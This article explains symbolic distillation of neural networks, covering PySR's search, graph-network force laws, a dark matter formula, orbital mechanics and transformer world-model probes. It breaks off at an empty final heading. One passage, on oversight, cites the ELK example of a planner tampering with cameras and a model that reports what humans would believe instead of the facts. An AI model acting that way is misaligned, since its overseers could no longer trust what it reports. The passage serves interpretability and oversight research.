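# Extracting equations and programs from trained neural networks

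## What it means to turn a trained network into an equation or a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far off the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When training stops, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Symbolic distillation attempts to write that function, or part of it, in a form people can read, such as an equation, a decision tree or a short program. Researchers call the trained network the teacher and the readable imitation the surrogate. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the purpose of a surrogate is to let a user reason with it directly instead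 of querying the teacher.

### Why the weights explain so little

Anyone with a trained network's file can print its weights, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the printout about what the network computes. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, often max(0, total), which turns negative totals into zero. Take a toy network with one input, x, and two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is max(0, x) − max(0, −x), so the file would list input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1. The network computes x, since 7 comes out as 7 and −7 comes out as −7, but it takes a little algebra to see this from the weights. Input weights of 10 and −10 with output weights of 0.1 and −0.1 give exactly the same function.

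Large language models have billions of weights, so nobody can work through the algebra. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinarily trained networks as dense webs in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to serve many distinct functions. A physicist who wants to know whether a network has learned that gravity weakens with the square of the distance therefore won't find a single weight that holds the answer. One response is to restrict the network during training so that it is readable. Extraction instead takes the network as it is, and most extraction work studies the function by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs, without examining the weights.

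### The procedure

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) describe a routine that fits most of the work in this field. Their paper presents *SymTorch*, a software package for networks written with the PyTorch library.

1. Choose the target, which can be the whole network or one component of it, such as a layer.
2. Run the network on sample data and record what goes into the target and what comes out.
3. Search for a short expression, tree or program that reproduces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
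4. If desired, remove the target and put the surrogate in its place, so that the rest of the network runs with a formula inside it.

The choice of target determines how hard the search is. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the true law applies one formula, g, to each of a hundred inputs, adds up the results, and applies another formula, f, to the sum. If there are a billion candidates for each formula, a search on the raw data has to consider 10^18 combinations. If a trained network already has one component that computes g and another that computes f, the two formulas can be searched for separately, with two billion candidates in total. This only helps when the network's design forces it to split the computation that way. Tan and colleagues warn that without such an inductive bias,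 a network may spread a single relationship over several components, so that a formula fitted to any one of them describes only part of the relationship.

Recording the teacher's outputs is easy, and unlike ordinary data collection it can supply unlimited examples, because the teacher can label any input. However, the surrogate is fitted to match the teacher only on the recorded inputs, so it may differ from the teacher on others.

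Replacing parts of a network with formulas usually requires further fitting, because small errors in each formula add up. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants in their formulas to the original data after making the replacement. SymTorch also lets users keep the formula fixed and train the surrounding network a little longer to compensate.

### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression starts from a form that a person has chosen, say y = a·x + b, and finds the best a and b. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. To do that, a computer needs a way of storing formulas that it can cut up and recombine, and the usual choice is the expression tree. Inputs and constants sit at the tips, or leaves, and each internal node is an operation on whatever hangs below it. The formula a·x + b looks like this:

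```
      +
     / \
    ×   b
   / \
  a   x
```

The tree has five nodes, so the formula's complexity is five in the standard count. Cranmer (2023) describes PySR, the most widely used open tool for the search, in detail in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, every operator, constant and variable counts as one by default, but users can change these values to reflect what they find simple. Cranmer argues that a simple expression is one the user finds easy to interpret, and a function familiar to a particle physicist may look strange to someone who studies fluids. SymTorch's default settings count a sine or an exponential as three.

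Once constants can take any real value, there are infinitely many formulas of even modest size, so nobody can try them all. PySR uses an evolutionary search instead. The 2023 version starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each three nodes in size. At each step it draws twelve formulas from a population and ranks them by error, with a penalty for sizes that are already common. It picks the best of the twelve nine times out of ten, and otherwise moves down the ranking. Then it copies the chosen formula and mutates the copy. A plus sign may become a times sign, a constant may shift, a new node may go in, or a single variable may replace a whole branch. About one step in a hundred is instead a crossover, in which two formulas swap branches. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, however good the old one is, which keeps the search from settling too early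 on one family of formulas.

PySR periodically simplifies the algebra, tunes the constants with a conventional optimiser and moves some formulas between populations. It doesn't simplify too often, because the search reaches some good formulas through redundant ones. For example, simplifying x·x − x·x would reduce it to zero, but a single mutation can turn the unsimplified expression into x·x − x·y.

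The search never returns one answer. It keeps the most accurate formula found at each complexity and discards the dominated ones. In the definition that *DeSyR* (2026) uses, one formula dominates another if its error and its complexity are both no greater and at least one of them is smaller. The formulas that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, a menu that runs from short and rough to long and accurate. Someone still has to choose from it, and PySR's selection score automates the choice. Number the formulas on the front from simplest to most complex, and write "loss" for the error. The score of formula j is then

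```
score_j = −log(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})
```

with the natural logarithm. It measures how steeply the error drops for each node added since the previous formula. Take three formulas:

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·x | 3 | 0.20 | none (nothing simpler to compare) |
| a·x + b | 5 | 0.02 | 1.15 |
| a·x + b + c/x | 9 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

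Adding b takes two nodes and cuts the loss tenfold, so the score is log(10)/2, about 1.15. Adding c/x takes four more nodes and cuts the loss by a tenth, for a score of −log(0.9)/4, about 0.03. The middle formula therefore scores highest, even though the longest one fits better. PySR's default rule also considers only formulas whose loss is within one and a half times that of the most accurate one (here 0.027), so it won't choose a formula that fits poorly just because it greatly improves on a shorter one.

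The score is a rule of thumb, computed without access to the true law. It rests on the judgement that scientists don't always adopt the most accurate equation available, and Cranmer defends that judgement from the history of science. The result also depends on luck, because the breeding is random. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a 2026 paper on combining the answers of several language models, fitted formulas to a small network's predictions on 196 items, running the search fifty times and looking for formulas that recurred.

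### Decision trees and programs

An equation suits a quantity that varies smoothly. Many networks make choices instead, and for those a decision tree is often the more natural surrogate. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. If the teacher were a network that controls a heating system, the whole surrogate might be

```
if temperature is 20 or more: heating off
else if a window is open:     heating off
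else:                         heating on
```

To use the tree, you start at the top and stop at the first line that applies. The tree has two tests and three end points, or leaves, two of which give the same answer. Its size is the number of tests. A tree-learning algorithm picks, at each point, the test that best separates examples with different answers. In distillation, those answers come from the teacher network. The algorithm records what the network did in thousands of situations and grows a tree that does the same.

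A program is the least restricted of the three forms. It can contain arithmetic and branches, as well as variables that store values and repeated steps, which formulas and plain trees can't contain. As with equations, a longer program can copy the network more closely but takes longer to read.

### Origins

Equation discovery and extraction from networks developed separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces equation discovery, the older of the two, to BACON, a project by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues whose programs rediscovered known laws by looking for constant ratios and products among measurements. Extraction from networks took a general form in 1996 with TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples near the bottom of the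 tree, so TREPAN generated new inputs that satisfied all the tests along a branch and had the network label them. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, its trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, though the difference on one task was not statistically significant. Free-form equation discovery reached a wide audience with *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), which used no network. Schmidt and Lipson tracked the motion of real pendulums and sliding carts and searched for quantities that the motion conserves. Their Pareto fronts tended to show a cliff, a complexity at which the error drops sharply, and for the double pendulum the formula at the cliff was the exact law of energy conservation. They described the search as free of prior knowledge about physics,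 but Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues combined the two approaches by using Eureqa, the program that came out of Schmidt and Lipson's work, to find equations that describe the inside of a trained network.

### Three yardsticks

How good is a surrogate? The literature uses three measures, and they can disagree.

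Fidelity is how often or how closely the surrogate's output matches the teacher's. For a classifier, Craven and Shavlik defined it as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. The strictest version requires identical outputs on every possible input, and many weaker versions fall between that and agreement on a finite sample.

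Task performance measures how well the surrogate does the task itself. For a classifier, it is the share of correct answers. For a policy, which is a rule that picks actions in a game or a machine, it is the return, the total reward collected in an episode. In the 1996 heart-disease test, the network was right on 84.5% of patients and the extracted tree on 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%. In recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%).

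Matching the teacher's internal steps means reaching the answer in the same way. Two programs can both sort a list perfectly, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list in half and merging the pieces, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. A discussion in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability research articles, suggests comparing their memory instead, since two programs with the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same program. For a network, the corresponding test compares the surrogate's intermediate values with the network's activity at each stage.

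### Why anyone wants a surrogate

The oldest reason to extract a formula is scientific. Kepler found a formula that fitted decades of planetary observations, and Newton later explained why it worked. A network that predicted the planets' motions equally well would have given Newton much less to work with. Cranmer argues that an extracted formula is valuable because it consists of operations that a field already uses, so a specialist can notice that a term resembles something familiar.

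Engineers and safety researchers also use extracted programs for proof, because a short program is a definite claim that software can check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies this to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The method takes a program proposed as an account of one part of a network and uses a solver, a tool that settles logical statements, to check whether the program and a simplified model of that part disagree on any input within a bounded set. In one test the solver found a disagreement. The network closed a string of code with a single quotation mark and the program used a double one, so the explanation was wrong. When no such input exists, the guarantee covers only the simplified model on that set of inputs, and the paper does not claim that the original network works the way the program does.

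The remaining reason applies to AI systems whose own accounts people can't simply trust. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it, but OpenAI calls relying on it entirely a brittle strategy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the underlying problem. In its example, a model predicts what security cameras will show, and a planner picks actions that lead to footage that looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the model would in some sense know this, since it predicted the doctored footage. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts when nothing on camera reveals them.

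Asking a model questions and rewarding correct answers may not be enough to make it report what it knows. People can only grade questions whose answers they can check, and on those questions a model that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that works out what a human viewer would believe, so training can't distinguish them. With a surrogate, people could read the computation directly instead of questioning the model, but they would still have to recognise what they were reading. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and an extracted formula whose variables correspond to nothing people have a name for would not provide that mapping.

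## Force laws and a dark matter formula from graph networks

Physics is a good field in which to try extraction because physicists already have names for the quantities that a network ought to compute. For interacting particles, the quantity of interest is the force between each pair. In their 2020 experiments, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on simulated particles whose force laws they had chosen, and looked for those laws inside the networks. They then applied the same procedure to a problem in cosmology that had no exact formula.

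### How a graph network divides the work

A graph network treats a physical system as a set of objects joined in pairs. It has two trainable parts, the message function and the node function, each a small neural network. The message function takes the data on a sender and a receiver and outputs a list of numbers, called the message. The graph network then adds up all the messages arriving at a receiver, entry by entry. The node function takes that total and the receiver's own data and outputs the prediction, in this case the receiver's acceleration.

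```
message from j to i:     e_ij = message(i, j)
total arriving at i:     E_i  = sum of e_ij over every other particle j
acceleration of i:       a_i  = node(i, E_i)
```

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of bodies, and the sum of the forces on a body, divided by its mass, gives its acceleration. During training, the network receives positions, velocities, masses and charges, and the error depends only on the predicted accelerations, so the messages are never compared with the true forces. The simulated laws included springs, electric charges, attractions inversely proportional to distance or to its square, and a force that is zero when two particles are close. Each simulation had four or eight particles in two or three dimensions.

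### Why a short message has to be a force

In a 2019 workshop paper, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer and colleagues first gave a mathematical reason to expect forces in the messages. They consider one receiving particle, with node function N. They ignore mass, so that N outputs the net force, and assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles.

1. With a single neighbour, N(e₁) = f₁, where e₁ is the neighbour's message and f₁ its force. With a different single neighbour, N(e₂) = f₂.
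2. With both neighbours present, the messages add and so do the forces, so N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂.
3. Therefore N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂). A continuous function with this property is linear, which means that N multiplies the message by a fixed table of numbers, a matrix.
4. If the message has as many entries as the force has components, N can produce every possible force only if the matrix is invertible. Running it backwards gives each message as a linear transformation of the force.

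In two dimensions, one message entry might equal 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 1.4 times the vertical force. Any such mix is possible, because the node function can undo it. With a hundred entries instead of two, the argument fails at the last step, because the matrix ignores 98 directions and the message can vary freely in them.

The argument also depends on assumptions that the experiments did not fully meet. Each network was trained on a fixed number of particles, so a constant offset in every message would not hurt its predictions. The offsets would always add up to the same total, which the node function could subtract. The extracted formulas do contain such constants.

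### Four ways to train the messages

To test the argument, Cranmer and colleagues trained four variants. The standard network has unrestricted messages with 100 entries. The bottleneck network's messages have two or three entries, matching the dimensions of the simulated space. The L1 network keeps 100 entries but adds a penalty proportional to their average absolute size, which pushes any entry that doesn't improve the predictions toward zero. The KL network draws each entry at random from a bell curve and adds a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, when that curve departs from a standard one. An entry carries no information if its curve always matches the standard one.

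They then fitted each of the two or three most informative message entries as a linear combination of the true force's components and recorded R², the share of the entry's variation that the fit explains. An R² of 1 means that the message is a linear transformation of the force. A tick in the table marks each case where symbolic regression later recovered the force law.

| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
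|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

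The results in the bottleneck column support the argument. Those in the L1 column support it for springs and the gravity-like forces, but not at all for charges. Poor prediction doesn't explain the failure. On charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest test error of the four variants (0.94, against 0.99 for the bottleneck), but its leading messages were unrelated to the force. Cranmer and colleagues offer no explanation. If the L1 variant failed this way on a system with an unknown law, its user would see good predictions and have no warning that the messages were unreadable.

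The ticks also warrant some caution. Cranmer and colleagues used PySR for the searches behind the table but Eureqa for the formulas they print. The KL network for springs in three dimensions counts as a success in the PySR runs, but it is also one of their examples of failure, in which Eureqa found only a mix of two coordinates with no dependence on distance.

### From messages to laws

For each search they recorded 5,000 examples of the most informative message entry. The inputs were the two masses, the two charges, the separations Δx and Δy (and Δz in three dimensions) and the distance r. Take the spring in two dimensions. It has a rest length of 1, so it pulls with a strength proportional to r − 1 along the line between the particles, and the horizontal part of the pull is proportional to (1 − 1/r)·Δx. A message entry should mix the two directions and may add a constant. The L1 network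 gave this:

```
expected:  (a·Δx + b·Δy)·(1 − 1/r) + c
found:     0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy − (0.60·Δx + 1.37·Δy)/r − 0.0025
```

Collecting terms turns the second line into the first, with a = 0.60, b about 1.37 and c close to zero. The search did not use a template for the formula.

The inverse-square law in two dimensions shows how a formula is chosen from the Pareto front. The best formula with 8 nodes is −184·Δy/r², which predicts the message with a mean error of 914. A 12-node formula, −142·m₂·Δy/r³, includes the sender's mass and the right power of the distance, and its error is 160. A 20-node formula adds the missing Δx term and a small constant, which reduces the error to 18. A physicist would recognise the law in both of the longer formulas, but only the 20-node one predicts the message well. The 12-node formula still has a slightly higher selection score, at 0.44 against 0.42.

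The receiver's mass, m₁, is missing from these formulas even though gravity depends on both masses. Tan and colleagues found the same omission when they repeated the experiment in 2026. They explained that the message function can either compute forces and leave the node function to divide by the receiver's mass, or do the division itself and send accelerations. Both arrangements predict equally well, so training cannot favour the one that sends forces. The extracted formula is correct, but it gives an acceleration where a reader might expect a force.

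Cranmer and colleagues also tried a network that predicts the system's total energy instead of force. This energy, as a function of positions and momenta, is called the Hamiltonian, and its derivatives give the motion. They required the total to be a sum of one term per particle and one per pair, so each message is a single number and needs no penalty. For charged particles, where the L1 network had failed, the search found a pair energy of 0.0019·q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form, plus terms that don't affect the motion.

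All these searches were feasible because the trained network let Cranmer and colleagues look for the force law separately from the node function. When they instead ran Eureqa directly on a system of six particles under an inverse-square force, it returned a poorly fitting equation for the horizontal acceleration of particle 2. The equation used coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but left out all masses and particle 2's own position. Tan and colleagues likewise report that symbolic regression on the raw particle data fails. Direct search is harder because the correct formula needs a separate term for each of the five neighbours, which takes roughly a hundred expression nodes in two dimensions, while the formulas recovered from messages have around twenty. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the direct search received the particles' raw features and the message search received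 precomputed separations and distances.

### The dark matter formula

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and collects in clumps called halos, where galaxies form. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict a halo's overdensity from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. Overdensity is the amount by which the matter density around the halo exceeds the average, divided by the average, so an overdensity of 1 means twice the average density.

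They used one snapshot of a published simulation, with 215,854 halos, and linked every pair closer than 50 distance units (a unit is about 3 million light years). That made some 30 million directed links. Of the 100 message entries in the L1 network, one varied noticeably across halos, and the other 99 were smaller by a factor of about a million. So the network had found, without instruction, that each neighbour's influence comes down to a single number. Fitting formulas to the message function and the node function and then joining them gave:

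```
overdensity of i  =  C1 + e_i / (C2 + C3·M_i)
e_i  =  sum over other halos j of  (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6·r_ij)^C7)
```

M is a halo's mass and r_ij is the distance between two halos. The comparison formula is the kind a cosmologist would write by hand. It adds up the mass within 20 distance units of a halo and scales the total according to that halo's own mass.

| Formula | Mean absolute error |
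|---|---|
| One constant for all halos | 0.421 |
| Hand-made, from masses | 0.121 |
| Extracted, from positions and velocities only | 0.120 |
| Extracted, with masses | 0.0882 |

The extracted formula has 27% less error than the hand-made one. The version without masses may be more useful in practice, since astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses. It uses the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass, which makes sense because heavier halos pull matter towards them faster.

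With its fitted constants, the extracted formula in effect adds up the mass inside a sphere, as the hand-made formula does, but with a slightly soft edge and a radius fitted to the data. The exponent on distance, C7, came out at 20.3, which is so high that a neighbour's weight stays almost constant out to a certain distance and then drops sharply. At nine tenths of the distance where the weight has halved, a neighbour still counts for about 89% of its full value, and at eleven tenths it counts for about 13%. The two formulas also differ in how the halo's own mass enters and in a small constant, C4, that the extracted one adds for each neighbour regardless of its mass. The extracted formula has seven fitted constants and the hand-made one has three, so some of the improvement may come from the extra freedom. Cranmer and colleagues connected the overall form to a known relationship between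 halo mass and environment, and left the remaining details for a later astrophysics study.

### The test on dense halos

A formula extracted from a network could reproduce the network's errors. To compare the two on unfamiliar data, Cranmer and colleagues removed all halos with an overdensity above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeated the procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form, and the refitted constants barely changed (C7 went from 20.3 to 21.3, and C2 from 3.80 to 3.77). They then tested the network and the formula on the dense halos they had removed.

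| | Error on training halos | Error on held-out halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network is clearly more accurate than the formula on halos like those it was trained on. On the dense halos, the network's error more than doubles, while the formula's rises by a tenth. A surrogate that approximates a network imperfectly can therefore still be more accurate than the network. Here the imperfection seems to have helped, since a short formula can't represent the details that the network had fitted to its training range.

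The dark matter result is the best single piece of evidence in the paper, but it comes from one simulation and one way of dividing the halos. After the search, the formula's constants were refitted directly to the simulation data, so the network contributed only the form of the equation. The paper gives no held-out error for the hand-made formula, so we can't tell how much of the extracted formula's advantage any short formula would share.

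Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) later reused the procedure, but not the formula, in *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*. They wanted to estimate Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy density that consists of matter, from the positions and speeds of halos. A larger network could already do this to within about 6%, but nobody could interpret it. They reduced it to a single round of messages with two numbers in each, checked that it stayed accurate, and used PySR to fit five equations to its parts. Then they simplified the equations by hand so that they respected the symmetries of space.

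The equations matched the network's accuracy on halos from simulations by six programs, although the training data came from only one of them. After retuning one constant, Shao and colleagues could also apply them to simulated galaxies from five further sets of simulations, each with its own model of how galaxies form. They speculate that the equations reflect a basic physical relation. However, the equations can give wrong answers for galaxy catalogues with densities outside the training range, and all the tests used simulations. The result comes from a largely different team and supports the general claim that short formulas generalize well, but it does not test the overdensity formula.

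### SymTorch's pruning and the Lorenz experiment

The bottleneck variant worked best in 2020, but it requires the researcher to know how many components the force has. Tan and colleagues, who wrote the software package SymTorch with Cranmer, tried to remove that requirement. Their pruned network starts with long messages. At intervals during training, it sets to zero the entries that vary least over about 10,000 sample inputs, until the message has as many entries as the force has components. Four force laws in two dimensions gave eight message entries to explain. Symbolic regression recovered the correct form for all eight with the pruned and bottleneck networks, six with the L1 network, and four each with the KL and standard networks. Some of these successes were partial, with one coordinate missing or a stray constant in a denominator.

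Tan and colleagues say pruning needs no prior knowledge of the dimension, but the schedule they describe finishes 65% of the way through training with the right number of entries left, and they give no rule for deciding where to stop. On a system with an unknown law, someone would still have to choose how many entries to keep, perhaps by watching for the point at which predictions get worse.

Tan and colleagues also studied the Lorenz system, which involves no particles. It is a set of three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. They simulated one long path and randomly mixed its three coordinates into ten numbers. Their network had to compress the ten numbers back to three with a linear layer, predict how those three would change with a small neural network, and expand the result to ten again. They then replaced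 the small network with formulas.

On unseen stretches of the original path, the network had a mean squared error of 8.18, compared with 15.65 for the formulas. Training the linear layers a little longer with the formulas fixed reduced the formulas' error to 12.66. On 200 new paths with random starting points, both formula versions had much lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb that suited its one training path.

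The extracted formulas differ from the Lorenz equations by more than a linear change of coordinates, however. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two variables, and such a change can't alter that, but two of the three extracted equations contain products of three, with small coefficients. The search therefore came close to the true law but did not recover it. It was helped by the fact that Tan and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which can produce only polynomials, and the Lorenz equations are polynomials. Formulas found with a different set of operations might not have worked as well on new paths.

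### How much did the design supply?

A sceptic could make the same objection more strongly about the particle experiments. The researchers assumed that objects interact in pairs, that one rule covers every pair, and that influences add up. They also supplied distances as inputs to the equation search, and in the bottleneck variant they fixed the number of force components. These choices supply a large part of Newtonian mechanics. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the paper by Cranmer and colleagues, one reviewer called the title misleading because the method extracts natural laws from graph networks, not symbolic models from deep learning in general. Another expected that earlier methods could handle the Newtonian and energy problems, asked for a comparison with one of them, and found the dark matter case much more impressive. A third admitted lacking the expertise to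 judge the new formula.

The architecture still does not determine the force law. It yielded springs, inverse-square attraction and a force with a sudden cutoff, depending on the data. The searches found how the force's strength varies with distance, mass and charge, which the architecture leaves open. The pairwise sum was not enough by itself, since the standard network also had it and its leading messages showed almost no trace of the force.

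A more damaging criticism is that the messages are not forces even when they correlate with them. Han, Kammer and Fink (2022), in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, called the linear correlation a necessary but not sufficient test. They retrained the 2020 network with short messages and found that the messages did not match the true forces. The messages also broke Newton's rule that two bodies push on each other equally and in opposite directions. Han and colleagues then replaced the trainable node function with a fixed operation that adds up the messages and divides by the receiver's mass. This network predicted accelerations only slightly better, but its errors on the pair forces were a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

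Part of the gap comes from how it was measured. Cranmer and colleagues claimed only that messages are linear transformations of forces, and an entry-by-entry comparison with the original force counts a rotated or rescaled one as an error. But rotation alone would keep the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. Constant offsets would break that rule, and so would messages that represent accelerations, because bodies with different masses accelerate differently under the same force. Symbolic regression can still recover the right law from such messages, as the successes show, but a reader has to work out which quantity the formula describes.

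The two networks made nearly equal predictions, but their internal computations differed enormously in how faithfully they matched the physics, because one design fixed one more step in advance. SymTorch's experiments with the heat equation fix even more. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten data points with a penalty for violating the heat equation, then extracted sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) for the temperature, with both constants within half a percent of the exact solution. The researchers had already supplied the law, so extraction only found a solution to it.

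Graph networks fall between that case and a network with no physics built in. They help a researcher who is confident that influences act in pairs and add up but doesn't know the rule for a single pair. If three bodies interact in a way that no sum over pairs can express, the linear argument is no reason to expect a readable message, even if the predictions are accurate.

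## Whether networks trained on orbits contain Newton's law

Graph networks yield force laws partly because their design already contains a place for a force. Planetary motion is a good test of how much depends on that design, because two very different descriptions predict orbits equally well. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later showed that these ellipses follow from a force that attracts any two bodies in proportion to the product of their masses and in inverse proportion to the square of the distance between them. Either description can predict where Mars will be next year, but Newton's also covers cannonballs and rockets. A network that predicts orbits well may have learned something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither.

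### A graph network trained on the solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the graph network method, previously used on simulated particles, to the solar system. The researchers downloaded the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10^18 kg) at half-hour steps from NASA's Horizons service. Horizons computes these from orbit models fitted to observations, so the data are not direct telescope measurements. The researchers trained the network on thirty years of motion starting in 1980 and validated it on the next three.

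Nobody gave the network any masses. Each body i instead has one trainable number, v_i, which training adjusts along with the weights:

```
pull of j on i:      F_ij = network(v_i, v_j, displacement between i and j)
pull of i on j:      F_ji = −F_ij
acceleration of i:   a_i  = (sum of F_ij over every other body j) / v_i
```

The second line is Newton's third law, the rule of equal and opposite forces. The division in the last line is his second law, F = ma, so v_i can only act as a mass. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1 to set the scale. They also rotated the whole system at random in each training step, so that the network could not rely on the planets lying nearly in one plane. They fed in the logarithm of the distance because distances in the solar system vary widely.

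The trained network predicted the next acceleration with a squared relative error of about 0.2%. The orbits computed from those predictions matched the real ones for a few months and then drifted away. For the symbolic regression, the team drew 500 examples that the network had not trained on, each a random pair of bodies at a random time. PySR received the learned masses, the displacement and the distance, and could use only the four operations of arithmetic. It tried over a hundred million expressions, and the one with the highest score was

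```
F = −G·M1·M2·(displacement) / r³
```

This is the inverse-square law, since the displacement in the numerator cancels one of the three powers of r. The fitted G was also very close to the true value.

The learned masses were less accurate, with a mean error of about 9.1% over all bodies and ten training runs. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, which cut the mean error to about 1.6%. Even before the refit, the formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from. With the refitted masses, it predicted orbits over the three validation years as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

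The remaining mass errors have a physical cause. The force on Venus is proportional to Venus's mass, so the mass cancels out of its acceleration, and Venus would follow the same path if it were somewhat heavier. Its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, and it has no moons. Lemos and colleagues found that the bodies with the least gravitational influence on others had the largest mass errors, and the correlation strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87 after the refit. The same cancellation complicates the transformer experiments below.

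The design fixed Newton's second and third laws and the addition of forces, and the network learned from the rotations that no direction is special. The data determined the rest, which was the dependence on distance, the product of the masses and all the numerical values. Lemos and colleagues state that the rediscovery was possible only because of the physics they had put in.

### A transformer trained to predict positions

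Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left out all of that physics. They asked whether learning to predict sequences gives a foundation model a world model. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on one broad prediction task and then adapt to many others.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of about a thousand positions. A transformer reads tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so they cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. Its R² on position was above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that assumes the planet has not moved, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times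 smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets because planets are so much lighter than their star. Every planet in the training data therefore follows a perfect ellipse. They computed the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any moment. A network trained on this data would predict it no better by representing forces rather than ellipses.

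### The inductive bias probe

No component of a transformer is constrained to represent a force, so there is no obvious place to apply symbolic regression. Vafa and colleagues looked instead at how the network learns new tasks. Many functions can fit a handful of examples, and a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should learn functions of the quantities Newtonian mechanics uses, and their probe tests whether it does.

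1. Choose the world model and list the quantities that matter in it, called the state. For a planet and its star, these are six numbers: the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses.
2. Make 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 orbit sequences, and each sequence has a label calculated from its state by a linear formula that differs from dataset to dataset.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new labels.
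4. Run all 100 copies on the same unseen sequences.
5. For every pair of sequences, measure how similar the copies' outputs are across the 100 datasets.
6. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions, and compare.

If the network relied on the state, it would give similar outputs for two orbits that the oracle treats alike. The transformer failed this test, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. The probe doesn't mark any single output as right or wrong, because several ways of extending a small dataset can be consistent with the same physics.

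Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. They used two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first rises when move sequences leading to the same board get the same output, and the second rises when sequences leading to different boards get different outputs. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. It did worst (0.46) on different boards that allow the same next moves, which it never needs to tell apart to predict the next move.

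A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the board from training. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, matching or beating the Othello-trained network on both measures. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to say which colour had more pieces, the one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also adapt better to such tasks, but in this pair the Othello-trained network adapted better without scoring higher on the probe.

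### Force formulas from the transformer

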